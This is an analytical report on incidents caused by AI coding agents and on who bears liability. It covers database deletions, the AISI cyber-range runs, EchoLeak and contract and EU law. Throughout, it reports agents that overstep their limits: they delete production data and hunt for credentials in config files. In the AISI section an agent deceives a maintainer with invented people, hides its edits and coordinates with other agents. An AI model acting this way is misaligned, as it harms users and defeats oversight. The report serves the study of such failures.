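Issue trackers, the public pages where users report faults to a software project, include many losses that newspapers never report. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to set up a database for a small set of development data. It chose an enterprise-grade database costing $375 a month without warning the user, who found out six months later from a bill for $2,400.

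*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) took that case from 16,586 issues on the trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary, well-meant use. The reviewers rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. An issue could have several labels. The most common was the violation of a constraint, such as changing files the user had told the agent to leave alone. Other labels included destructive operations, with 134 cases, and getting around access controls, with 100. More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, as the PocketOS agent was.

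The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the issues, but that isn't a failure rate, because people open issues to complain or ask for something, and a session that goes well produces no issue. People are also more likely to report severe losses, which would raise the share of failures rated high or critical.

The reviewers agreed closely on how to label the issues, but the people who wrote the issues may still have described the events incorrectly. The issues often omit the user's exact prompt, as Crane's post does. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded 86 cases of "deception", meaning that the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and they make no claim about intent.

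The researchers dropped six agent frameworks from the collection because most of the issues in those projects concerned the tools rather than the underlying models. That made sense for a study of model behaviour, but it removed many cases in which the harness might have been at fault. The remaining 547 cases are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often the developer is to blame and how often the tool vendor is.

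### Surveys that blame AI-written code

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software. Of these, 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the past six months. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it benefits if companies believe that AI is causing more of them.

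Other vendors have published similar figures. Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* and heise online's *AI code increasingly leads to production failures* report two of them, and Checksum (2026) announced its own.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Period | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 engineering leaders | Six months | Incident or outage linked to the use of AI coding tools | 81% |
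| New Relic | 200 American technology managers | Six months | Production failure tied to AI-generated code | 82% |
| CloudBees | More than 200 executives | Not stated | Errors, security flaws or slow performance after release, related to AI-generated code | 81% |
| Checksum | 105 engineering leaders | 90 days | Production incident originating in AI-generated code | 61% |

The surveys asked different questions, so their similar percentages don't confirm one another. A slow web page could count in CloudBees's survey but might not in Undo's. Checksum's lower figure, 61%, covers only 90 days, so it may not conflict with the others. If 61% of organisations have an incident in any 90 days and the two halves of a six-month period are independent, the share with at least one incident in six months is 1 − 0.39², or about 85%. The same organisations probably have incidents repeatedly, so the true figure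 would be lower and closer to Undo's.

None of these percentages says how often AI-written code fails. Suppose that every organisation releases *n* AI-assisted changes in six months and that each change independently has a chance *p* of causing an incident. The share of organisations with at least one incident is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to equal 81%, *p* must be about 1 in 60 if *n* is 100, but only about 1 in 6,000 if *n* is 10,000. Large companies release many changes, so most of them would report an incident even if AI-written code were very reliable. Most would probably also report an incident linked to code that people wrote, so readers need that figure for comparison.

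TechTarget cites a figure that looks more like a rate. According to a survey by Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools, 45% of deployments involving AI-generated code lead to problems. In the same survey, 72% of organisations reported a production incident tied to AI code. If 45% of deployments caused incidents, an organisation with just ten such deployments would almost certainly have had one. So either "problems" include many things much smaller than an incident, or the 45% is a guess by the respondents.

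Senior leaders also may not know what caused a particular outage. In Undo's survey, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to an issue's root cause being misdiagnosed. If wrong diagnoses are that common, these leaders may have wrongly linked some incidents to AI tools and missed AI's role in others.

The surveys are weaker still as evidence about agents, because AI-written code and an agent's actions affect production differently. Code usually takes effect only after a person or an automated process has tested and released it, which may be weeks later, while an agent's command takes effect when the harness runs it. The PocketOS deletion did not result from AI-written code in production, so New Relic's and Checksum's wording would probably exclude it. Undo's broader wording would include it, but would also include an outage caused by a faulty line that a programmer had accepted from an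 autocomplete tool, with no agent involved. The 81% is therefore not the share of companies harmed by an agent's action.

Surveys that ask whether AI has made things better or worse give a less alarming picture. Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026) describes one by the software company Flux, in which about a third of respondents thought AI created more issues, about a third thought it created fewer, and the rest saw no real change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, comes closer to measuring a difference. According to TechTarget, it linked higher AI use to greater instability, a measure that combines how often changes fail with how often teams have to redo them. But this is a correlation across teams, and teams that use more AI may differ in other ways, such as how often they release. A better test would compare agent-written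 and human-written changes of similar size in the same project, and count how many of each the team later had to reverse.

### What an approval shows

When an agent has done damage, an approval in its event log may not mean that a person considered the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention after seeing many of them. Gomes and McPeak make the same point about Cursor users in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Both posts introduce features that replace most prompts with automatic checks, and stressing the weakness of prompts helps justify those features. The claim is still plausible, since people often click through other repeated prompts, such as cookie notices, without reading them.

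The 93% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of all requests. The relevant figure is the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which a tool vendor could measure by inserting harmless imitations of such requests and counting the refusals.

For an investigator, the value of an approval depends on what the request looked like. Let *J* mean that the user read and understood it, and *A* that the user approved it. The approval is evidence of judgement only if

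P(*A* | *J*) / P(*A* | not *J*)

is well above 1. For a routine-looking request, attentive and inattentive users both nearly always approve, so the ratio is close to 1 and the approval reveals almost nothing. If the request plainly said that it would delete the production database, a user who understood it would normally refuse. The ratio would then be below 1, and an approval would suggest that the user had *not* taken it in, unless there was some reason to want the deletion. An approval can still prove that the user authorised the command, which is a separate matter and may count heavily in a dispute over a contract.

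Users often let coding agents run without manual approval, which leaves no approval to interpret. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so the share is probably higher now. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That seems reasonable, though experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.

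Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor, too, now uses an automatic reviewer by default for new users, and that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once. If one of the other chats ends in a deletion, it makes little sense to blame the user for a bad approval, because no one was asked to approve anything. It is more useful to ask whether the user chose the mode or merely left it on, and why the vendor's reviewer allowed the command.

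Anthropic also analyzed 998,481 of agents' tool calls from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, but this is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Just under half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures also cover other kinds of work.

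An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session. If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They almost certainly aren't, since an agent that sends emails will make many irreversible calls and one that edits files may make none. A call can also look more or less harmful than it is. The deletion at PocketOS would have looked irreversible, but Railway reversed it. A command that runs a project's tests looks harmless even when the tests erase a live database.

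The same study also includes sessions that nobody posts about. When Claude Code stopped its own work, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. So the model often asks when it lacks a credential, but the study does not show how often it looks for one instead, as it did at PocketOS.

Anthropic has seen that happen internally. In one example adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, an agent tried to change a production database. Anthropic says it had described this tendency to take unwanted initiative in the system card (the document on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Anthropic therefore knew of the general tendency, which bears on its share of the responsibility,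 but a few chosen examples do not show how often it occurs.

### Rebuilding incidents without the suspected cause

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the causes named in public reports could produce the reported harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications. Each replication has two versions that differ only in the hazard that the report blames. If *H* is the hazard, its effect on a given model is

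τ = P(harm | *H* present) − P(harm | *H* removed).

Because the researchers set *H* themselves, a clear difference is evidence of causation, not just correlation. They use software to inspect the files and databases afterwards for harm, rather than relying on the agent's account.

A reconstruction of the Replit deletion used a project whose tests ran on the production database and a control whose tests ran on a temporary one. Current models erased the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This suggests that Replit was right to give the live app its own database after the incident. The reconstruction doesn't show exactly what happened in July 2025, because its agent destroys the data by running tests, whereas the Replit agent, according to its own output, had run `db:push`.

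Across all the replications, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. In 62 of the 72 original incidents that had caused real harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary danger while doing what its task required. Adding a warning that named the danger and its consequence reduced the harm rate for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length about something else left the rate between 83% and 98%. Those rates are far above the 18% to 33% found across all the replications, presumably because the warning test used situations in which the models had already failed.

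The 18% to 33% range is the chance of harm once the hazard is present. It doesn't give the overall chance that a coding agent will cause harm at work, because how often real projects contain such hazards is unknown. A rebuilt incident may also differ from the original. In the Medicare replication, agents entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions by using a sign-in saved in the browser, but the dispute over the real portal was about whether guests could get in without a login.

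### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, has published an incident count with a known denominator. On 28 July 2026, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all of them using automated searches and expert reading. They found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test.

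| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agent left behind, which protects other users but makes the account harder for outsiders to check. AISI says it intends to have METR conduct an independent review.

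Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this rate does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents a hacking task and open internet access, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Almost none of these conditions are present when a programmer asks for a change to a website. Such conditions can matter a great deal, as OpenAI found when it ran ExploitGym with its coding product's harness and instructions.

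The 8% figure is also less reliable than 122 runs would suggest, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes the 19 actions mainly to a single sustained effort by one agent. The same events could therefore count as 19 actions, ten runs or one incident, and a news-based database would probably record them as a single entry.

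## Who answers in contract and in law

A business that loses data because of a coding agent usually has a contract with the tool vendor, the platform provider or both, and a court would normally start with that contract. The standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer. Third parties have no such contract and must rely on general law, which can give them a better claim than the customer has.

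### What the standard terms promise

Under the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, users must evaluate Cursor's suggestions and bear all the risk of using them. The definition of "Suggestions" includes code, outputs and "other functions", which is probably broad enough to cover a shell command. Under a separate clause, users who enable automatic code execution without manual review accept the risk of outages, data loss and security flaws. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the general clause on risk to June 2025, ten months before PocketOS lost its database.

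Other vendors also make the customer responsible for review. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for a customer's "failure to review" output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit the intended use and where a person should review them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require users to provide oversight that fits the task and its possible consequences. That clause covers "dots and related agentic features". It may not cover Codex, which has its own short clause only on software licences.

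The vendors offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs when a third party sues. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities for output cover only intellectual property claims. The vendor may pay for the lawsuit if an agent copies another company's code into a customer's product, but it won't if the agent deletes records belonging to the customer's clients.

Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, has more explicit rules for agents. Under its *Terms of Service*, a customer who enables an outside agent to use the account, for example by giving it credentials, agrees to be "legally bound" by what the agent does on the customer's behalf. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) explains that the company takes this approach because it cannot determine afterwards which actions the customer knew about. The hosting company's log in the library example could not show this either,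 but Vercel's clause makes it less important to establish.

The clause would be harder to apply to an agent like the one at PocketOS, which used a token nobody had given it, because the wording supports arguments on both sides. A customer could argue that it had never enabled the agent to use the hosting account, and that a deletion nobody wanted was not done on its behalf. The platform would reply that leaving a token in a file the agent could read was enough to enable it.

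Vercel's customers also agree that their agents are "electronic agents" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted. The act allows programs to form contracts without a person reviewing each one. The rule fits an agent that orders a larger server, but it is less relevant when an agent deletes a database, because the deletion does not form a contract.

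### What a business could claim for a lost database

The published terms indicate roughly what a company in PocketOS's position could recover, though PocketOS may have had different terms. Anysphere replaces its standard terms with a negotiated agreement for some organisations, and nothing on record shows that PocketOS used Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026).

| Terms | What the customer must do | What the company excludes | Most the company would pay |
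|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, for Cursor | Evaluate suggestions, and provide safeguards if code runs automatically | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Railway, enterprise | Make its own backups | Loss and recovery of data, and lost business | Twelve months' payments |
| Anthropic, commercial | Decide where human review is appropriate | Lost data, profits and business | Twelve months' fees |

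Suppose a business paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month, and the deletion cost it $50,000. Cursor's liability would be capped at $1,200 and Railway's at $6,000, so even if the business won against both, it would recover at most $7,200, or about 14% of the loss. It might recover nothing, because the exclusions apply before the caps.

The customer's best argument against Cursor may rest on the word "enabling". Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor now uses an automatic reviewer by default for new users, so a user who never changed the setting could say that Anysphere had enabled it. Anysphere could still rely on the general clause about suggestions. The customer might also point to the documentation that Crane quoted, which promised guardrails against destructive commands. But the terms define the documentation as part of the service, and Anysphere provides the service "as is", meaning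 without a promise about its quality. A claim that the company had misled its customers might survive that disclaimer where a contract claim would not, because consumer-protection statutes often limit what a seller can disclaim.

Railway's exclusions and cap do not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. PocketOS could argue that Railway was grossly negligent because it had built a 48-hour delay for deletions and knew that its API bypassed the delay. That argument would be difficult because California law governs the agreement, and California courts generally reserve gross negligence for a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Railway had told another customer how the API worked, had received a valid token, and had kept disaster backups. Its failure to add the delay to the API looks more like ordinary carelessness, which the cap covers.

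Under the agreement, Railway also owes customers credits when defects make its service unavailable. If availability falls below 95% in a month, Railway credits the full monthly fee. In a 30-day month, that takes an outage of more than 36 hours, and PocketOS's was probably about that long. Railway could answer that nothing was defective because its server had carried out the request exactly as sent. A successful claim would bring a credit of only one month's fee, and the customer must have reported the outage within 72 hours of discovering it.

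The customer's own conduct would come up in either dispute. Railway's agreement warns against using its service as the only place to store data, and *Use Cases*, part of Railway's current documentation, advises production users to set up backups and practice restoring them. PocketOS had a separate copy, but it was three months old.

Anthropic is in a different position because PocketOS used its model through Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms distinguish its customer, here Cursor's maker, from the "Users" of that customer's product. Unless PocketOS had supplied its own Anthropic API key, it probably had no contract with Anthropic to enforce. Without a contract, Anthropic might also be unable to rely on its liability cap against PocketOS. PocketOS could then sue in negligence for its whole loss, but it would have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and breached it.

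The terms can also require the customer to pay the companies. If PocketOS's negligence led a rental firm to sue Railway over missing bookings, Railway could ask PocketOS to cover the cost of the claim. PocketOS would also have contracts with the rental firms, but the terms of those contracts are not public. A small software company can therefore owe its clients more than it can recover from its suppliers.

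Pursuing both suppliers would also be awkward. Anysphere's current terms send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, while Railway's send them to San Francisco. Each company could blame the other without the other there to respond, and the combined liability caps would probably not cover the fees of one set of lawyers.

### Negligence and the Hugging Face intrusion

Someone without a contract can sue for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316*, summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The injured party normally has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

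American judges sometimes test for ordinary care with a comparison that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Courts rarely have numbers to put into it, but it shows why warnings matter so much. For OpenAI, the alert of 27 June raised *P* sharply, and the burden of pausing the test was only a delay.

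Hugging Face would have a stronger argument about OpenAI's conduct on 7 July than about the June run, because the attack did not come from that run. By July, OpenAI had received two alerts, yet it resumed hacking tests without its product safeguards and without preventing agents in separate sandboxes from communicating.

OpenAI could point to the two flaws in Hugging Face's systems, but in California a claimant's own carelessness reduces compensation in proportion to its share of the fault without defeating the claim. The type of loss would be a harder problem for Hugging Face. Many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and Hugging Face's main costs may have been staff time and outside specialists. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its servers, which are property.

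OpenAI could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that its agents autonomously caused the harm, because California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars that defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added the section, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the state's labour federation supported it.

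The new section does not make anyone liable for harm merely because an AI system was involved. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, adds that they can present evidence of other people's fault. A developer could not argue that "the model did it", but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen a model looking for someone else's credentials.

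The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) recognised that courts might struggle with foreseeability because autonomous systems behave unpredictably. The law does not remove that difficulty, so developers' own records matter. Anthropic had described its model's tendency to take unwanted initiative before the PocketOS deletion, which would make it hard to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable. A developer that had never tested for the behaviour might find that argument easier to make, although a court could ask why it had not tested.

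The section probably has little effect on Railway, which did not develop, modify or use PocketOS's agent. Its chief executive could still blame a "rogue customer AI". PocketOS did use the agent, so it could not make the same argument if one of its rental firms sued it in California. The law also would not stop Amazon from calling the Kiro outage user error, because that blames a person and not the agent.

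### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the matplotlib post

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

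In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and courts do not have to follow its decisions.

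If a court extended this reasoning to the matplotlib case and treated MJ Rathbun like the airline's chatbot, the operator would count as the publisher of the post about Scott Shambaugh, whether or not they had read it first. The operator could not then use the excuse that the agent wrote it unprompted.

Shambaugh would still have to prove the other elements of a defamation claim. Much of the post was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, which American law often protects, whereas Moffatt relied on a false statement about a fare. American courts also require some fault. When the target is a private person, that usually means at least negligence, and letting an agent publish about real people without reading its posts might well qualify. Shambaugh would first need a court order to get the operator's name from GitHub or a model provider. Moffatt didn't face this problem because the chatbot was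 on Air Canada's own site.

The analogy fits a deletion less well. Moffatt was a customer who relied on information from a company's system, whereas Crane's agent harmed the company that was using it. Attributing the agent's act to PocketOS would help Railway rather than help PocketOS recover anything.

### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates Europe's rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

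The Directive treats software as a product. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, includes AI systems and software used as an online service in this category. Free, open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the law should treat an AI provider as a manufacturer, but source code by itself counts as information, not a product. A paid coding agent is therefore very likely a product, but a free harness maintained by volunteers may not be.

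If the user who lost about 240 gigabytes to Codex on Windows had been in the EU, using a version released after the deadline, he would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and most people would expect an agent not to empty folders they had never mentioned.

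He might have trouble showing what went wrong inside the software, and here the Directive would help him:

- If he presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court could order OpenAI to disclose relevant evidence it held, with protection for trade secrets.
- If OpenAI did not comply, the court would presume that the product was defective. It would do the same if he showed that an obvious malfunction had caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
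- If the claim was still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, and he had shown that a defect or causal link was likely, the court would presume it.

OpenAI could rebut any of these presumptions. It could also say that it no longer had the session transcript. The disclosure rule covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that had deleted the transcript under its normal retention policy might have nothing to hand over. The presumption for difficult cases could still help the user, but he would first need other evidence that a defect was likely.

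The type of damage might be a larger obstacle. Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data only if they do not use the data for professional purposes. The recitals also exclude data used for both personal and professional purposes. They add that someone who can retrieve the data at no cost, for example by downloading it again, has not necessarily suffered a material loss. Of the things this user listed, the source code might be for work, and he could probably download the game files again. Family photographs would support a much stronger claim.

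PocketOS would have no claim under the Directive even if it were a European company, because only natural persons can claim and its bookings were professional data. The same would be true of most deletions that make news. When a private person does have a claim under the Directive, the manufacturer cannot use its terms to exclude or cap liability, so a student who lost a private photo collection could be better protected than a business that lost its only product.

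The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, which might have helped some businesses, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Logging and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logging and incident reporting, but most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of infrastructure such as electricity grids. An ordinary coding agent is not among them. Using the agent to write hiring software does not make it high-risk, although the finished software might be.

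The provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging. Both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

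Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including companies behind coding agents, have also had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A serious incident has to involve harm such as death, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deleted database might count as serious harm to property, but the legal text is unclear on this. A weekend without car-rental bookings seems unlikely to qualify.

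The Hugging Face intrusion is a stronger candidate for the reporting duty, but most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The AI Office would have to decide whether a commercial model's conduct in an internal test triggers the duty.

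Older laws may cover part of this gap. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the accidental loss or destruction of personal data is a breach. The organisation responsible for the data must normally report the breach within 72 hours of learning about it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If PocketOS had been European, it might therefore have had to help its clients report the missing bookings, regardless of what deleted them. No equivalent duty would have required Cursor or Anthropic to keep a record of the session.

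### Investigations, lawsuits and insurance

American authorities have started to investigate, but this does not yet help anyone recover a loss. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry covering several AI companies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, if a vendor advertised a safeguard against destructive commands and the safeguard did not work, the commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive without deciding who lost what in a particular session.

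Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. A Senate inquiry can obtain documents and testimony, as Australia's did, but it cannot award compensation. Hawley could use his to ask why the on-call staff let the June test continue.

No court appears to have published a judgment on who pays when a coding agent deletes a customer's data. Low liability caps make such lawsuits hardly worth bringing, and in the best-known cases the customers got most of their data back. Anthropic's commercial terms also require disputes to go to private arbitration, where a decision may never become public.

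Insurance may not cover the loss either. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would seldom matter for a lost database, because the standard policy already excludes electronic data from covered property. A business would need cyber or professional cover. Many such policies are designed for attacks, so the business should check whether its policy also applies when its own software does the damage using a valid credential.

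### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict everything it will do. Since the machine cannot bear responsibility either, he concluded that nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

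Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning during use. The model behind a coding agent normally stays the same during a session, so its developer can test the model that customers will use. But testing does not make every action predictable, and his argument does not depend on continued learning.

A more serious objection is that people can control a risk without predicting the particular event. A dog owner may not know whom her dog will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and can use a lead. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard also argues that people can be held responsible in several ways, including by demanding an explanation from them, and that complex technology does not make these impossible.

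The matplotlib post comes closest to Matthias's description, if the operator's account is true. But it was fairly obvious that letting an agent publish posts about real people without reading them first was dangerous. The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit the description at all, because OpenAI had weeks of warnings.

In the PocketOS case, the relevant knowledge was split among Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS. Each can therefore say with some justification that it did not foresee this particular deletion, but that does not excuse any of them from taking the precaution it could take.

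*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame from other things that can be missing, such as a public explanation. This distinction fits the Kiro outage better than Matthias's argument does. Amazon was plainly responsible for preventing the outage, but it has not published the explanation outsiders would need to divide responsibility among the people and teams involved.

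### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

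The crumple zone idea is easy to overuse. It assumes that the person blamed had little control, but people near an automated system sometimes do make the decisive mistake. Grigorev could have read the list of proposed changes, but he let Claude Code apply them without doing so. He knew the tool well enough to teach it. When he accepted the blame, he seems to have described his own part accurately, although the agent ran the command.

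The Kiro incident is a better fit, but only if Kiro deleted the environment without asking. The engineer would then have had little chance to prevent the deletion, and calling it "user error" would shift the blame from Amazon's product and access rules to one employee.

OpenAI's on-call staff could end up in the same position, because the company's report makes the decision to let the June run continue look like theirs alone. It records their advice to continue but omits what authority they had to stop a hacking test, what they had heard about earlier sightings of the message board, and whether anyone had told them what should count as an emergency.

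Vendors' terms can assign customers the blame in advance for failures they have little power to prevent. The terms require the customer to review what the agent does, although users who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely. A review clause is reasonable when the customer sees a readable request and has time to consider it, but much less so when the request identifies a production database only by a string of letters and digits, or when the harness shows no prompt at all.

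## The records that would have settled each case

A suitable record would show whether a customer saw a readable request before an agent acted, but nobody has published one for PocketOS or Kiro. An investigator also has to know which records to ask for, and that depends on what might have gone wrong.

### Possible causes and the evidence for them

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the chain of causes behind the final mistake. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the agent: its training data and feedback, learning method, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and harness. These stay the same from one use to the next, so one fault can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors are specific to the job and include the task, the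 tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

An incident can have causes in all three groups, as the PocketOS deletion probably did.

| Group | Possible cause at PocketOS | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
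| System | Training had left the model too ready to act on its own, or the harness failed to stop the command | System prompt, harness logs, the developer's change logs, access to the same model version |
| Contextual | A vague request, a powerful token within reach, an API that deleted at once | The user's prompt, documentation of the tools, the state of the volume before and after |
| Cognitive | The agent misjudged which environment the volume belonged to, or never considered asking | Reasoning trace and tool calls, in order |

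Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show that public information about an incident can be insufficient. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The researchers could not tell from the published advisories whether the model had misidentified the hidden instructions as the user's or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway, and the two explanations call for different repairs.

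The framework also separates what a company should report from what it should only keep. An incident report would include the exact model and system version, harmless settings, a description of the tools, and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete, timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, and a history of changes to each model version. It would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, and a record of how the agent got access to it. Investigators could ask for these records if the case deserved it.

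The note on access needs an extra category for credentials an agent finds on its own. Ezell and colleagues give as examples a tool with no access requirements, a credential from the user or the developer, and an account the agent creates itself. PocketOS's agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file.

A larger gap is that none of Ezell and colleagues' three groups covers management, although the aviation scheme they cite starts with an organisation's practices and its supervision of staff. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not have to stop. That advice was not part of the agents' design, the task or the agents' reasoning. To examine that advice, an investigator who had every item on the list would still need the staff's messages.

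### What an attack adds

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, extended the list to security incidents, in which someone attacks the agent. They drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. They want a record of every read and write of the agent's stored memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there and wait for a later session to read it. They also want records of the identity behind each tool call, the messages between agents, and the chain of delegation back to whoever first gave the task.

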